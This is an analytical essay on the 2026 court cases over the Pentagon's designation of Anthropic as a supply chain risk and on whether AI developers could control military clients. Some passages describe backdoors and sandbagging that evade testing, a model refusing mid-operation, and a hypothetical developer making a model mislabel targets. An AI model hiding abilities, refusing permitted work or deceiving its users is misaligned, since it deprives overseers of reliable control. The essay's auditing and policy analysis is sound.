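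Users notice when a model refuses a request, but they may not notice if it gives slightly worse answers on certain subjects. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws up to 50 percent more often when the request mentioned topics that Beijing considers politically sensitive, even though those topics were irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training. In the California case, the US government's lawyers feared a deliberate change of this general kind, arguing that Anthropic might alter Claude before delivery.

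### Checking a new version

In principle, specialists can check a new F-35 mission data file entry by entry, though some allies may not be allowed to. A simple program can list every entry that differs from the previous file, and someone who knows a missile radar can see if an entry gives the wrong frequency for it.

The same comparison between two versions of a model with 500 billion weights might show that nearly all the weights had changed, and no weight means anything on its own. A checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, can confirm that a unit is running exactly the version that testers approved, but the testers have to use that version to learn how it behaves.

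When testers run the same cases through the old and new versions of a model, the total scores can hide new mistakes. If the old version gets 920 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 935, the new one may have corrected 45 mistakes and made 30 others. Those 30 are worth reading one by one. If they all concern the same country or type of vehicle, the testers should ask the developer why.

Changing one detail at a time can reveal a bias that an overall score would hide. The testers might ask for the same supply plan for two armies, changing only the country's name, and compare how often the model refuses and how good its plans are. They should include requests that the client may legally make but that a cautious developer might have trained the model to refuse.

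Finding rare faults takes far more questions. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of questions, the chance that *n* random questions all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, testers need about 3/*p* questions, or 300,000 for a fault that affects one question in 100,000. Computers can ask that many, but testers also need a reliable way to mark the answers.

Random questions are almost useless for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Testing them all at a million a second would take about four years, and testing every four-word phrase would take about 200,000 years.

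After the tests, a client can run the new version beside the old one for several weeks while staff act only on the old one's answers. If problems appear later, the client can return to the old version, though with a hosted service this is possible only until the developer retires it. For important questions, a client can also consult a second developer's model and investigate any disagreement. An accidental fault may affect both models, but two rival companies are unlikely to have planted the same hidden behaviour.

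Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that finding hidden behaviour is possible but unreliable, and depends heavily on access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. A client of a hosted service has the same limited access as the fourth team. A client with its own copy is better off, but developers rarely hand over their training data.

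Taylor and colleagues at the British institute reported a less encouraging result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to hide part of their ability, and another team tried but could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. A little further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability.

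In early 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor and can sometimes reconstruct the trigger. It needs the model's files, and it works best when the trigger always produces nearly the same output. A client could scan an open-weight model this way before adopting it. A clean result would be somewhat reassuring, though a cleverly built backdoor might still go undetected.

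A cautious client can also delay an update while its own testers and other users look for faults. By Epoch's average, a three-month delay would leave the client about 4 points further behind. That matters little for a model that sorts routine reports. But a team defending a network against an enemy with the newest model may decide it can't wait, and accept a version it has barely tested.

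## The court cases over Claude in the Pentagon's systems

The Pentagon tests every new version of Claude before using it. In 2026, in two cases that grew out of the same dispute, its lawyers tried to persuade the courts that this testing did not protect it enough against Anthropic. They lost in California in August and won in Washington in September.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would select a target and launch a strike on its own. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California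 found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk in the company before 2 March 2026.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

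Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A client with good testers could check the claim about reliability, but the claim about surveillance is largely political, since Amodei was asking the Pentagon to accept limits that Congress has not passed.

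Hegseth objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

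Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered companies doing business with the military to have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

On 3 March Hegseth signed two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, each under a different statute, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told all its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

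### The government's theory and Anthropic's reply

Michael had written the case against Anthropic himself, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or back doors. If Anthropic thought someone had crossed one of its red lines, it could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation.

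In Michael's account, the risk had grown during the talks. A manageable business disagreement became more serious as Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, then asked, as he understood it, for a say in operational decisions, and then took the argument to the press. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. Its staff could not access a deployed model, as Ramasamy's declaration had set out, and the Pentagon tested each new version and decided whether to install it. Anthropic had also stated its two limits openly for two years, which a saboteur would presumably not have done.

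The government changed its argument quickly. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions.

At the hearing in Washington in May, Judge Gregory Katsas invited both sides to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time". He said the Pentagon still had a model it could not predict, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

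The risk that Claude might stop working without any action by Anthropic is a better argument than the one about a kill switch. For example, an air-defence headquarters might use Claude to sort radar tracks and recommend which ones to shoot at. If a raid came too fast for officers to approve each shot, the model might treat the task as autonomous killing and stop. Testers could look for this by rehearsing such raids, but they would have to think of the ones that trigger it. A new red line would not affect a model already in service, though Anthropic could train it into the next version.

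### The California ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found it undisputed that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivery. The government had also produced no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss a fault if Anthropic planted one.

Section 3252 of the military code, the statute before Lin, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts. Congress was worried about malicious code and counterfeit parts when it passed the statute, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin thought a vendor that argued openly over a contract did not fit that description, however stubborn it was.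 Otherwise the Pentagon could apply the label to any supplier it found too difficult to trust.

She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

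Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. She found the evidence in the orders, in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and Trump called it "radical left". The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms but said nothing publicly. Its lawyers said it would have, but they had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. This implied that the government would have acted against the company even if it had accepted the terms.

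Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fear. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered using a law meant for essential suppliers. Michael was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic the day after the designation, and officials later discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model.

These facts weaken the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its software, since the Pentagon would not seek a contract with a company it suspected of sabotage. They weaken the complaint about Anthropic's restrictions much less. If the Pentagon valued Claude and objected only to the restrictions, it would have tried to buy Claude without them, threatened to compel the company, and excluded it when both failed.

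Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also confirmed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. Her ruling set aside the section 3252 designation and barred most of the agencies from enforcing Trump's order. The government's lawyers had already conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

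### The Washington ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress requires cases under that statute to start there. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not yet decide which side was right about the law.

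On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, writing for himself and Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

Anthropic readily admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority's reasoning starts there. The statute applies when anyone might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it in order to deny, disrupt or manipulate what it does. The majority counted this training as manipulation because it shapes how the model works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as calling this a "certainty" rather than a mere risk.

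Anthropic replied that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", which describe wrongdoing. The majority disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they found that the word does not always imply bad intent and that Congress was concerned with what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

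To explain why such restrictions endanger national security, he pointed out that they had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

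There seems to be little evidence of past refusals. In the best documented case, the Centers for Disease Control had trouble with the commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the overseas operation. However, Katsas did not need proof that Claude had failed in combat, because the statute concerns risk.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. They concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. They thought the Pentagon had treated the company fairly by notifying it promptly and letting it contest the decision afterwards.

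### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, thought the majority had stretched the statute too far. In her view, Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that builds safety restrictions into its product and tells the customer about them. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

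She was also worried about the next contractor that disagrees with a defence secretary. She wrote that it would have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her distinction matters to clients because they can plan around a limit only if the vendor discloses it. They can then give the forbidden task to another model or to an officer, or refuse to sign the contract. The majority's best answer is that it may be unclear what even a disclosed limit covers, and that a soldier whose system stops working is in the same danger whether or not the developer meant well.

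### How two statutes gave two results

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| What the exclusion protects | National security systems | Information technology in agencies' supply chains |
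| Must the agency warn the supplier first? | The statute does not require it | Yes, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Must it find that milder measures are not reasonably available? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The designation stands |

Section 4713 refers to "any person", which is broader than "an adversary" in section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit majority relied on that difference to explain why its ruling was compatible with Lin's. Section 4713 also uses "manipulate", which is broader than "subvert" in section 3252. A judge could therefore find, without contradiction, that Anthropic fell under section 4713 but not under section 3252.

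The statutes' wording explains less about the other disagreements. Both statutes require the Pentagon to find that milder measures are not reasonably available. Lin found only a bare statement to that effect, with no sign that anyone had considered alternatives. The majority in Washington accepted the finding. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had told them that the Pentagon could simply stop buying from the company. Swingle replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly.

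The government had a reasonable point that ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from contractors' systems, since much of the Pentagon's access to the model came through integrators such as Palantir. But Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already limit subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred. The Pentagon could also have written a ban on Claude into particular contracts.

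On free speech, the two courts looked at different measures. Lin reviewed Trump's order to the whole government and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, both full of insults and far broader than any military need. The majority in Washington reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to explain as an ordinary reaction to a failed negotiation. Even so, the courts reached different conclusions about what motivated the same officials during the same week.

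### Control, trust and deference

The courts disagreed less about what Anthropic could technically do than their results suggest. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. By the time of the Washington ruling, the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model and on updates the company might supply later.

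Anthropic decides through training what a new version of Claude will refuse, but the client sees that version before using it. The company cannot remotely change a model that troops already depend on in the Pentagon's classified networks. Katsas's phrase "willing and able" is therefore accurate about the next model but would be wrong about the one already in service.

The courts disagreed over how far to accept the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic. Lin looked for a concrete reason to expect interference and found only that Anthropic had asked questions and criticised the government in public. She observed that many software suppliers could hide a harmful change in an update, so that ability alone did not set Anthropic apart.

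Katsas and Rao deferred much more to Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the May hearing they asked whether a court could second-guess him at all. Their opinion treats balancing a new technology's risks as part of his job. Judges often defer on national security because they have little information of their own about military needs and would not be blamed if a system failed. Katsas and Rao's deference allowed the secretary's prediction to stand, but it is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

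The Washington ruling is therefore weak evidence that a developer controls its military client. The majority found that the Pentagon could lawfully refuse to accept the risk of Anthropic stopping an operation, and did not have to find that Anthropic could actually stop one.

### Could an ordinary vendor now be a supply chain risk?

FASCSA had been a tool against hostile or compromised suppliers. National Law Review's legal briefing for contractors, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, warns that the government may now be able to use the statute against domestic vendors whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

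Read literally, the majority's definition is very broad. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so each certainly "manipulates" its product. A satellite company that cuts off fast-moving terminals manipulates how its service works to deny it to some users. A cloud company that closes an account under its terms of service, or a software firm that retires an old version, might also fit the definition.

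In its ruling, the majority cited Anthropic's power to restrict Claude, along with actual refusals, a dispute about a live operation and a contract term the company would not accept. A vendor that has the power to shut off a service, but has never used it against the government or threatened to, could argue that its case is different. The statute covers only information technology, so it probably doesn't apply to a manufacturer that withholds spare parts. The agency's head must also sign a finding that exclusion is necessary.

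Those limits depend heavily on the official who applies them, though. If a court will accept a brief statement that nothing milder would work, a defence secretary who has fallen out with a supplier can probably write one. The label is easiest to use against vendors with the least leverage, because they are easier to replace. The Pentagon could hardly exclude Lockheed Martin while flying more than 700 F-35s that only Lockheed Martin can update, even though the company has far more power over those aircraft than Anthropic had over Claude.

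It also gives the government a strong threat in contract talks. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Some of that harm came from orders that Lin has since blocked. But a smaller company might accept almost any terms to avoid even the remaining exclusion.

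The majority's finding of "certainty" rested on Anthropic's open account of what it trains Claude to refuse. Developers who read the opinion may therefore decide to say less about their models' restrictions, and their military clients would then know less about what they are buying. The Pentagon could prevent this by requiring disclosure in every contract, provided it does not punish the companies that comply.

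Section 4713 lets American agencies protect themselves from a vendor, but it does not help foreign clients. An ally worried about an American developer's restrictions would need its own law and another supplier.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Rehearing requires the agreement of a majority of the court's active judges and is rarely granted. Under the federal rules, the winning side may respond to a request only if the court asks it to, so the judges evidently did not reject this one outright.

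In the original appeal, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. Former senior national security officials filed a brief for the company, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta joined another with a research institute, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google also filed one. The government's brief came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. The former officials' views deserve attention because some of them once ran the forces that would suffer if a vendor's product failed, but they did not persuade the majority in September.

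Until a court or the Pentagon changes the designation, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with them. If Anthropic won a rehearing and then the case, contractors could use the model for military work again wherever their contracts allowed it. The Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company.

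## Whether dependence would give an AI developer practical control

The appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear losing Claude in the middle of an operation. For practical control, a developer would have to be able to stop the operation, and be able to afford it. The argument that dependence gives a developer this power runs as follows:

1. The client's force cannot fight as planned without what the developer supplies.
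2. No one else can supply it.
3. If the supply stops, the force loses capability before a replacement is ready.
4. The developer can withhold the supply and survive the consequences. It therefore has negative control over the force.
5. By attaching conditions to its supply again and again, the developer can turn this veto into direction, and so gain positive control.

Negative control requires all of the first four conditions to hold at once. A force may rely heavily on a model, but the developer has little leverage over that force if another company can take over within a day.

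### Can the force fight without the model?

American forces already use AI models widely. More than 1.3 million War Department personnel used the GenAI.mil platform in its first five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts, according to the department's May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military used Claude during the war with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

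The developers also help fit their models to military work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon.

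Heavy use does not prove dependence. The 1.3 million people who used the Pentagon's AI sent tens of millions of prompts in five months, an average of between 15 and 70 each, or fewer than one every other day. Most of them could presumably stop without much trouble. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had cited only usage as evidence that its AI was succeeding.

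Dependence is greater in the units that matter most than across the Pentagon as a whole, which probably does not depend on a model yet. A headquarters that has cut its planning staff because of Maven depends on its model, as does a drone unit whose model finds the targets. A commander can test for dependence by having the staff work without the model for a day and measuring how much they get done.

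### Can anyone else supply it?

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock". Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), written before Oracle was added, reports Emil Michael's view that relying on one company would have been irresponsible. He said the Pentagon sought several providers after learning that its one partner did not want to work on its terms.

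The Pentagon effectively has fewer than eight suppliers to choose from for models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter mainly for the computers on which models run, and Warren pointed out that Reflection had not released a model. That leaves OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which develop leading closed models, and Nvidia, which offers open ones. A Pentagon official admitted that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

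Signing an agreement also does not by itself give users access to a model. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August. Vincent (2026) calls the integration long-anticipated in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

A more serious objection is that the other developers might refuse the same uses as Anthropic. OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions or directing autonomous weapons. A person familiar with one company's agreement told reporters that the agreement called for human oversight whenever the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. If the Pentagon wanted a model to pick and attack targets on its own, it might not get one by switching developers.

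Google's terms seem looser. Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* cites a report that they allow "any lawful government purpose". Michael said guardrails were negotiable with each company. The Pentagon has not published the terms, and Warren asked whether it had offered any of the eight companies something it had refused Anthropic.

Even so, no single developer now seems able to deprive the Pentagon of a capable model for ordinary work such as sorting intelligence. Having alternatives also gives the Pentagon leverage over developers. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

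An ally is in a different position, because all eight companies are American. A foreign army that had contracts with all of them would be well protected against a dispute with OpenAI, but not against a US government order like the one Anthropic received on 12 June.

### Will a replacement arrive in time?

Suppose a force loses a fraction *f* of its output when its model stops, and needs *r* days to bring in a replacement that works equally well. It then loses

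*f* × *r*

full days of operations. A force that loses half its output for 60 days has lost the equivalent of 30.

This explains why the Pentagon could take more than seven months to replace Claude without an obvious disaster. The old model kept working until the new ones were ready, so *r* was large but *f* was close to zero. If the developer switches off a hosted model, *f* jumps to its full value within minutes. If the client holds the weights, *f* starts near zero and grows only as the frozen model falls behind.

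A client can lower *f* in advance by keeping enough people trained to do the work by hand, and can lower *r* by keeping a second model connected and tested. Both measures cost money and look wasteful in peacetime. An unused standby model also tends to fail when it is needed, because its prompts and connections were set up for an older version of the system. The client could avoid this by giving the second model a tenth of the real work every week, but it would then have to pay for two models and train staff on both.

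### Can the developer afford to withhold?

The best evidence on cost comes from Anthropic, which only refused to drop two contract terms and did not withhold anything. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the resulting blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If that is right, the government's retaliation cost Anthropic at least ten times the value of its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million.

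Trump also posted that Anthropic had to be helpful during the six-month phase-out, or he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduces the post in its August order. An American developer that switched off a model in the middle of an American operation could expect a much harsher response. The government could try to force it to keep supplying the model under the Defense Production Act, and the soldiers' families, the press and most of Congress would probably support the government.

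Still, Anthropic survived the blacklisting. The same court order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using the company's new Mythos model in April, about a month later. A government finds it hard to keep punishing a company whose next product it wants. Companies also sometimes give up revenue on principle. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision suited the US government, however, so although it shows that the company can bear a commercial loss, it doesn't show whether the company could withstand retaliation from its own government.

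A small foreign client has far fewer means of retaliation. It can sue, or ban the developer from a market that may matter little to the developer. The claim that a developer can withhold updates or support without serious harm to itself is therefore most plausible when the client is small and foreign and the US government doesn't object.

### How buyers have reacted

A developer that withheld its model would also worry its other customers, and the F-35 gives some idea of how much they might punish it. Doubts about the jet spread in March 2025, after Washington suspended aid to Ukraine. *Trump's handling of Ukraine and tariffs has NATO rethinking the U.S.-made F-35* (Neuman, 2025) reported that Portugal's defence minister had cited the American stance on NATO as a reason to reconsider replacing 28 F-16s with F-35s. TGRT Haber, relaying a Japan Times article, reports that Denmark has also begun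 to question its orders. In the same article, Philippe Lagassé, a military procurement specialist at Carleton University, says the limits on Starshield deeply shook NATO allies.

Canada has gone furthest in public, with Prime Minister Mark Carney ordering a review of its planned purchase of 88 F-35s in March 2025, amid Trump's trade war and threats of annexation. CityNews' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026) reports that the review should have finished a year earlier, and that Lloyd Axworthy, a former foreign minister, has warned that Washington controls the jet's software. At the end of October 2026, the defence minister said the government would take all the time it needed, according to CityNews' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026).

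Canada has kept buying F-35s. It has committed money for at least 16, ordered spare parts and received its first two. Dagens PS's *Läckta dokument* reports that Canada has set aside funds for another 14. The article also describes a leaked air force paper that sets out a future built around the F-35 and Canadian-made drones. The leaked paper does not mention the Swedish Gripen, the main alternative. The defence ministry confirmed that the paper was genuine, but the paper describes itself as a framework for discussion rather than policy. Yvan Blondin, a retired general, warned that relying only on the F-35 would let a future American administration restrict how Canada used its jets and drones.

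The Gripen would not remove that risk because its engine, made by the American company GE, is subject to American export controls, as El Español's *Canadá recibe sus primeros F-35 de Lockheed Martin* (2026) points out. A mixed fleet would also need two supply chains, two training systems and two maintenance organisations. Canada would get some benefit from a second supplier of software and mission data, but Washington could still block engine parts for both fleets.

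Canada has other reasons to hesitate besides dependence. The purchase price has risen from 19 billion to 27.7 billion Canadian dollars, and Saab, which makes the Gripen, offers to build aircraft in Canada if it gets an order for at least 40. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay comes from fear of a cut-off. After nineteen months of doubt, Canada had not announced any cancellation of its purchase from Lockheed Martin.

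An AI developer would probably lose customers faster than a fighter manufacturer would. An air force chooses a fighter for decades, but a ministry can move its next AI project to another company within months, as the Pentagon did. Allies that have not yet adopted a developer's model have the least to lose by choosing another, just as Portugal had no F-35s to give up when its doubts began.

Buyers can also demand a model that refuses less often. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports on a Pentagon document requesting a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The government's lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Under either account, the Pentagon asked for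 the clause, so it was trying to reduce a developer's built-in restrictions as well as its reliance on one company.

### From a veto to direction

A veto can steer a client's choices to some extent. Suppose a government is deciding whether to attack a port, attack a railway, or do nothing, and values these options at 10, 7, and 0. A developer that prefers the railway attack can get it by refusing to support the port attack.

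But refusals can only remove the government's options. Suppose the developer wants the government to bomb a neutral neighbour, which the government rates at −20. Even if the developer vetoes every other action, the government will still prefer to do nothing. To bring about the attack, the developer would have to threaten to stop all service unless the government carried it out. The threat would work only if the government rated losing the service below −20 and trusted the developer to continue it after the attack.

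Each such demand also gives the client another reason to pay for a replacement, so repeated demands should weaken the developer's control. But replacing the model takes time. A country at war may have to obey for three months while its engineers install another model, and a lot can happen in that time. A developer could therefore direct a client in principle, but only for about as long as a replacement takes, and only if losing the model would be worse for the client than almost anything the developer asked.

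Anthropic's conduct does not fit the pattern of a vendor making new demands once its client depends on it. Anthropic kept the same two bans for two years and gave up most of its other restrictions when the Pentagon objected. The new demands came from the Pentagon, the client.

### A developer objects on day 10

In this invented example, a small state defends itself with drones that all rely on one American developer's model. The model finds targets in the drones' video, sorts reports and plans routes, and officers approve every strike. Without the model, officers can do this work by hand, but the force can carry out only 40 percent of its usual missions. A replacement takes 90 days to install, and the war will last 90 days. On day 10, the developer learns that the force is about to attack a power station across the border and says it will not support the attack. These assumptions do not especially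 favor the developer or the state.

With hosted inference, the developer may learn of the planned attack from the force's questions, if the contract allows it to read them, or from a leak. The government refuses to cancel the attack, and the developer closes the account. Within minutes the force's output drops to 40 percent of normal, and the replacement will not be ready until day 100. The force loses 60 percent of its output for 80 days, equivalent to 48 full days of missions, and averages 47 percent of normal output over the whole war.

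If the state already has a second model that it can put into service in ten days and that supports 90 percent of normal missions, it loses six days' worth of missions during the switch and seven more over the rest of the war. The total loss is 13 days instead of 48, and missions average 86 percent of normal. The developer still does some damage, but a government could reasonably decide to accept it.

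The developer has not necessarily stopped the attack on the power station in either case, because the force can still fly 40 percent of its missions and can use them for this operation first. The developer has hampered the whole war effort without reliably preventing the one operation it objected to. It could instead refuse only images of the area around the power station, but officers might well be able to examine that small area themselves.

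The developer would do better by threatening to withdraw service than by withdrawing it. If the government values the attack at less than 48 days of missions and believes the threat, it will call off the attack. But it may doubt the threat, because carrying it out would leave a country under attack without much of its defence for 80 days, in full view of every other military customer. The developer's veto would also last only as long as Washington tolerated it, since Washington could press the company to restore the service, as Trump reportedly did with Musk over Starshield, or forbid it to do so.

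If the state holds the weights on its own machines, the developer can still cancel the contract, withdraw its engineers and refuse to supply the next version. The drones would keep flying as before, and by the end of the war the frozen model would have fallen about three points behind on Epoch's index. Losing the engineers might hurt more if something broke that only they knew how to fix.

The developer could have built a restriction into the model before delivery. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains Claude on broad principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom, so a model trained this way might refuse a task that no one had specifically prohibited. But it would refuse that kind of task whenever an officer described it in similar words, including in exercises before the war. If the developer changed its mind later, that would not make the model start refusing on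 day 10.

A refusal would not give the developer positive control, but the government might give in to a threat and issue the order itself, or the developer might deceive the officers. With hosted inference, the developer could make the model label an empty warehouse as an ammunition depot, and officers who approved strikes based only on the model's output would attack the warehouse. The deception would often fail if they checked each target against another source. With local weights, the developer would have to build the deception into the model before delivery, without knowing where the war would be. There is no public evidence that any developer has done either, and such deception would be sabotage rather than a dispute over terms.

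The danger of developer control would be much greater if the state let the model launch strikes without an officer's approval, because whoever could change the model's instructions would then command the drones. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare incidentally protects a client from Anthropic, since an officer must still approve strikes.

### Who should have the last word?

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, supports the government on grounds of accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can review what officials do, but the public cannot vote out the head of a technology company. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to national defence and then decide when the country may use its product, and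 that military operations cannot depend on "a private permission structure".

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk even if the vendor, in this case Anthropic, does not intend sabotage. A commander who is unsure whether the model will work must plan for its failure, which takes time and people even if the model never fails.

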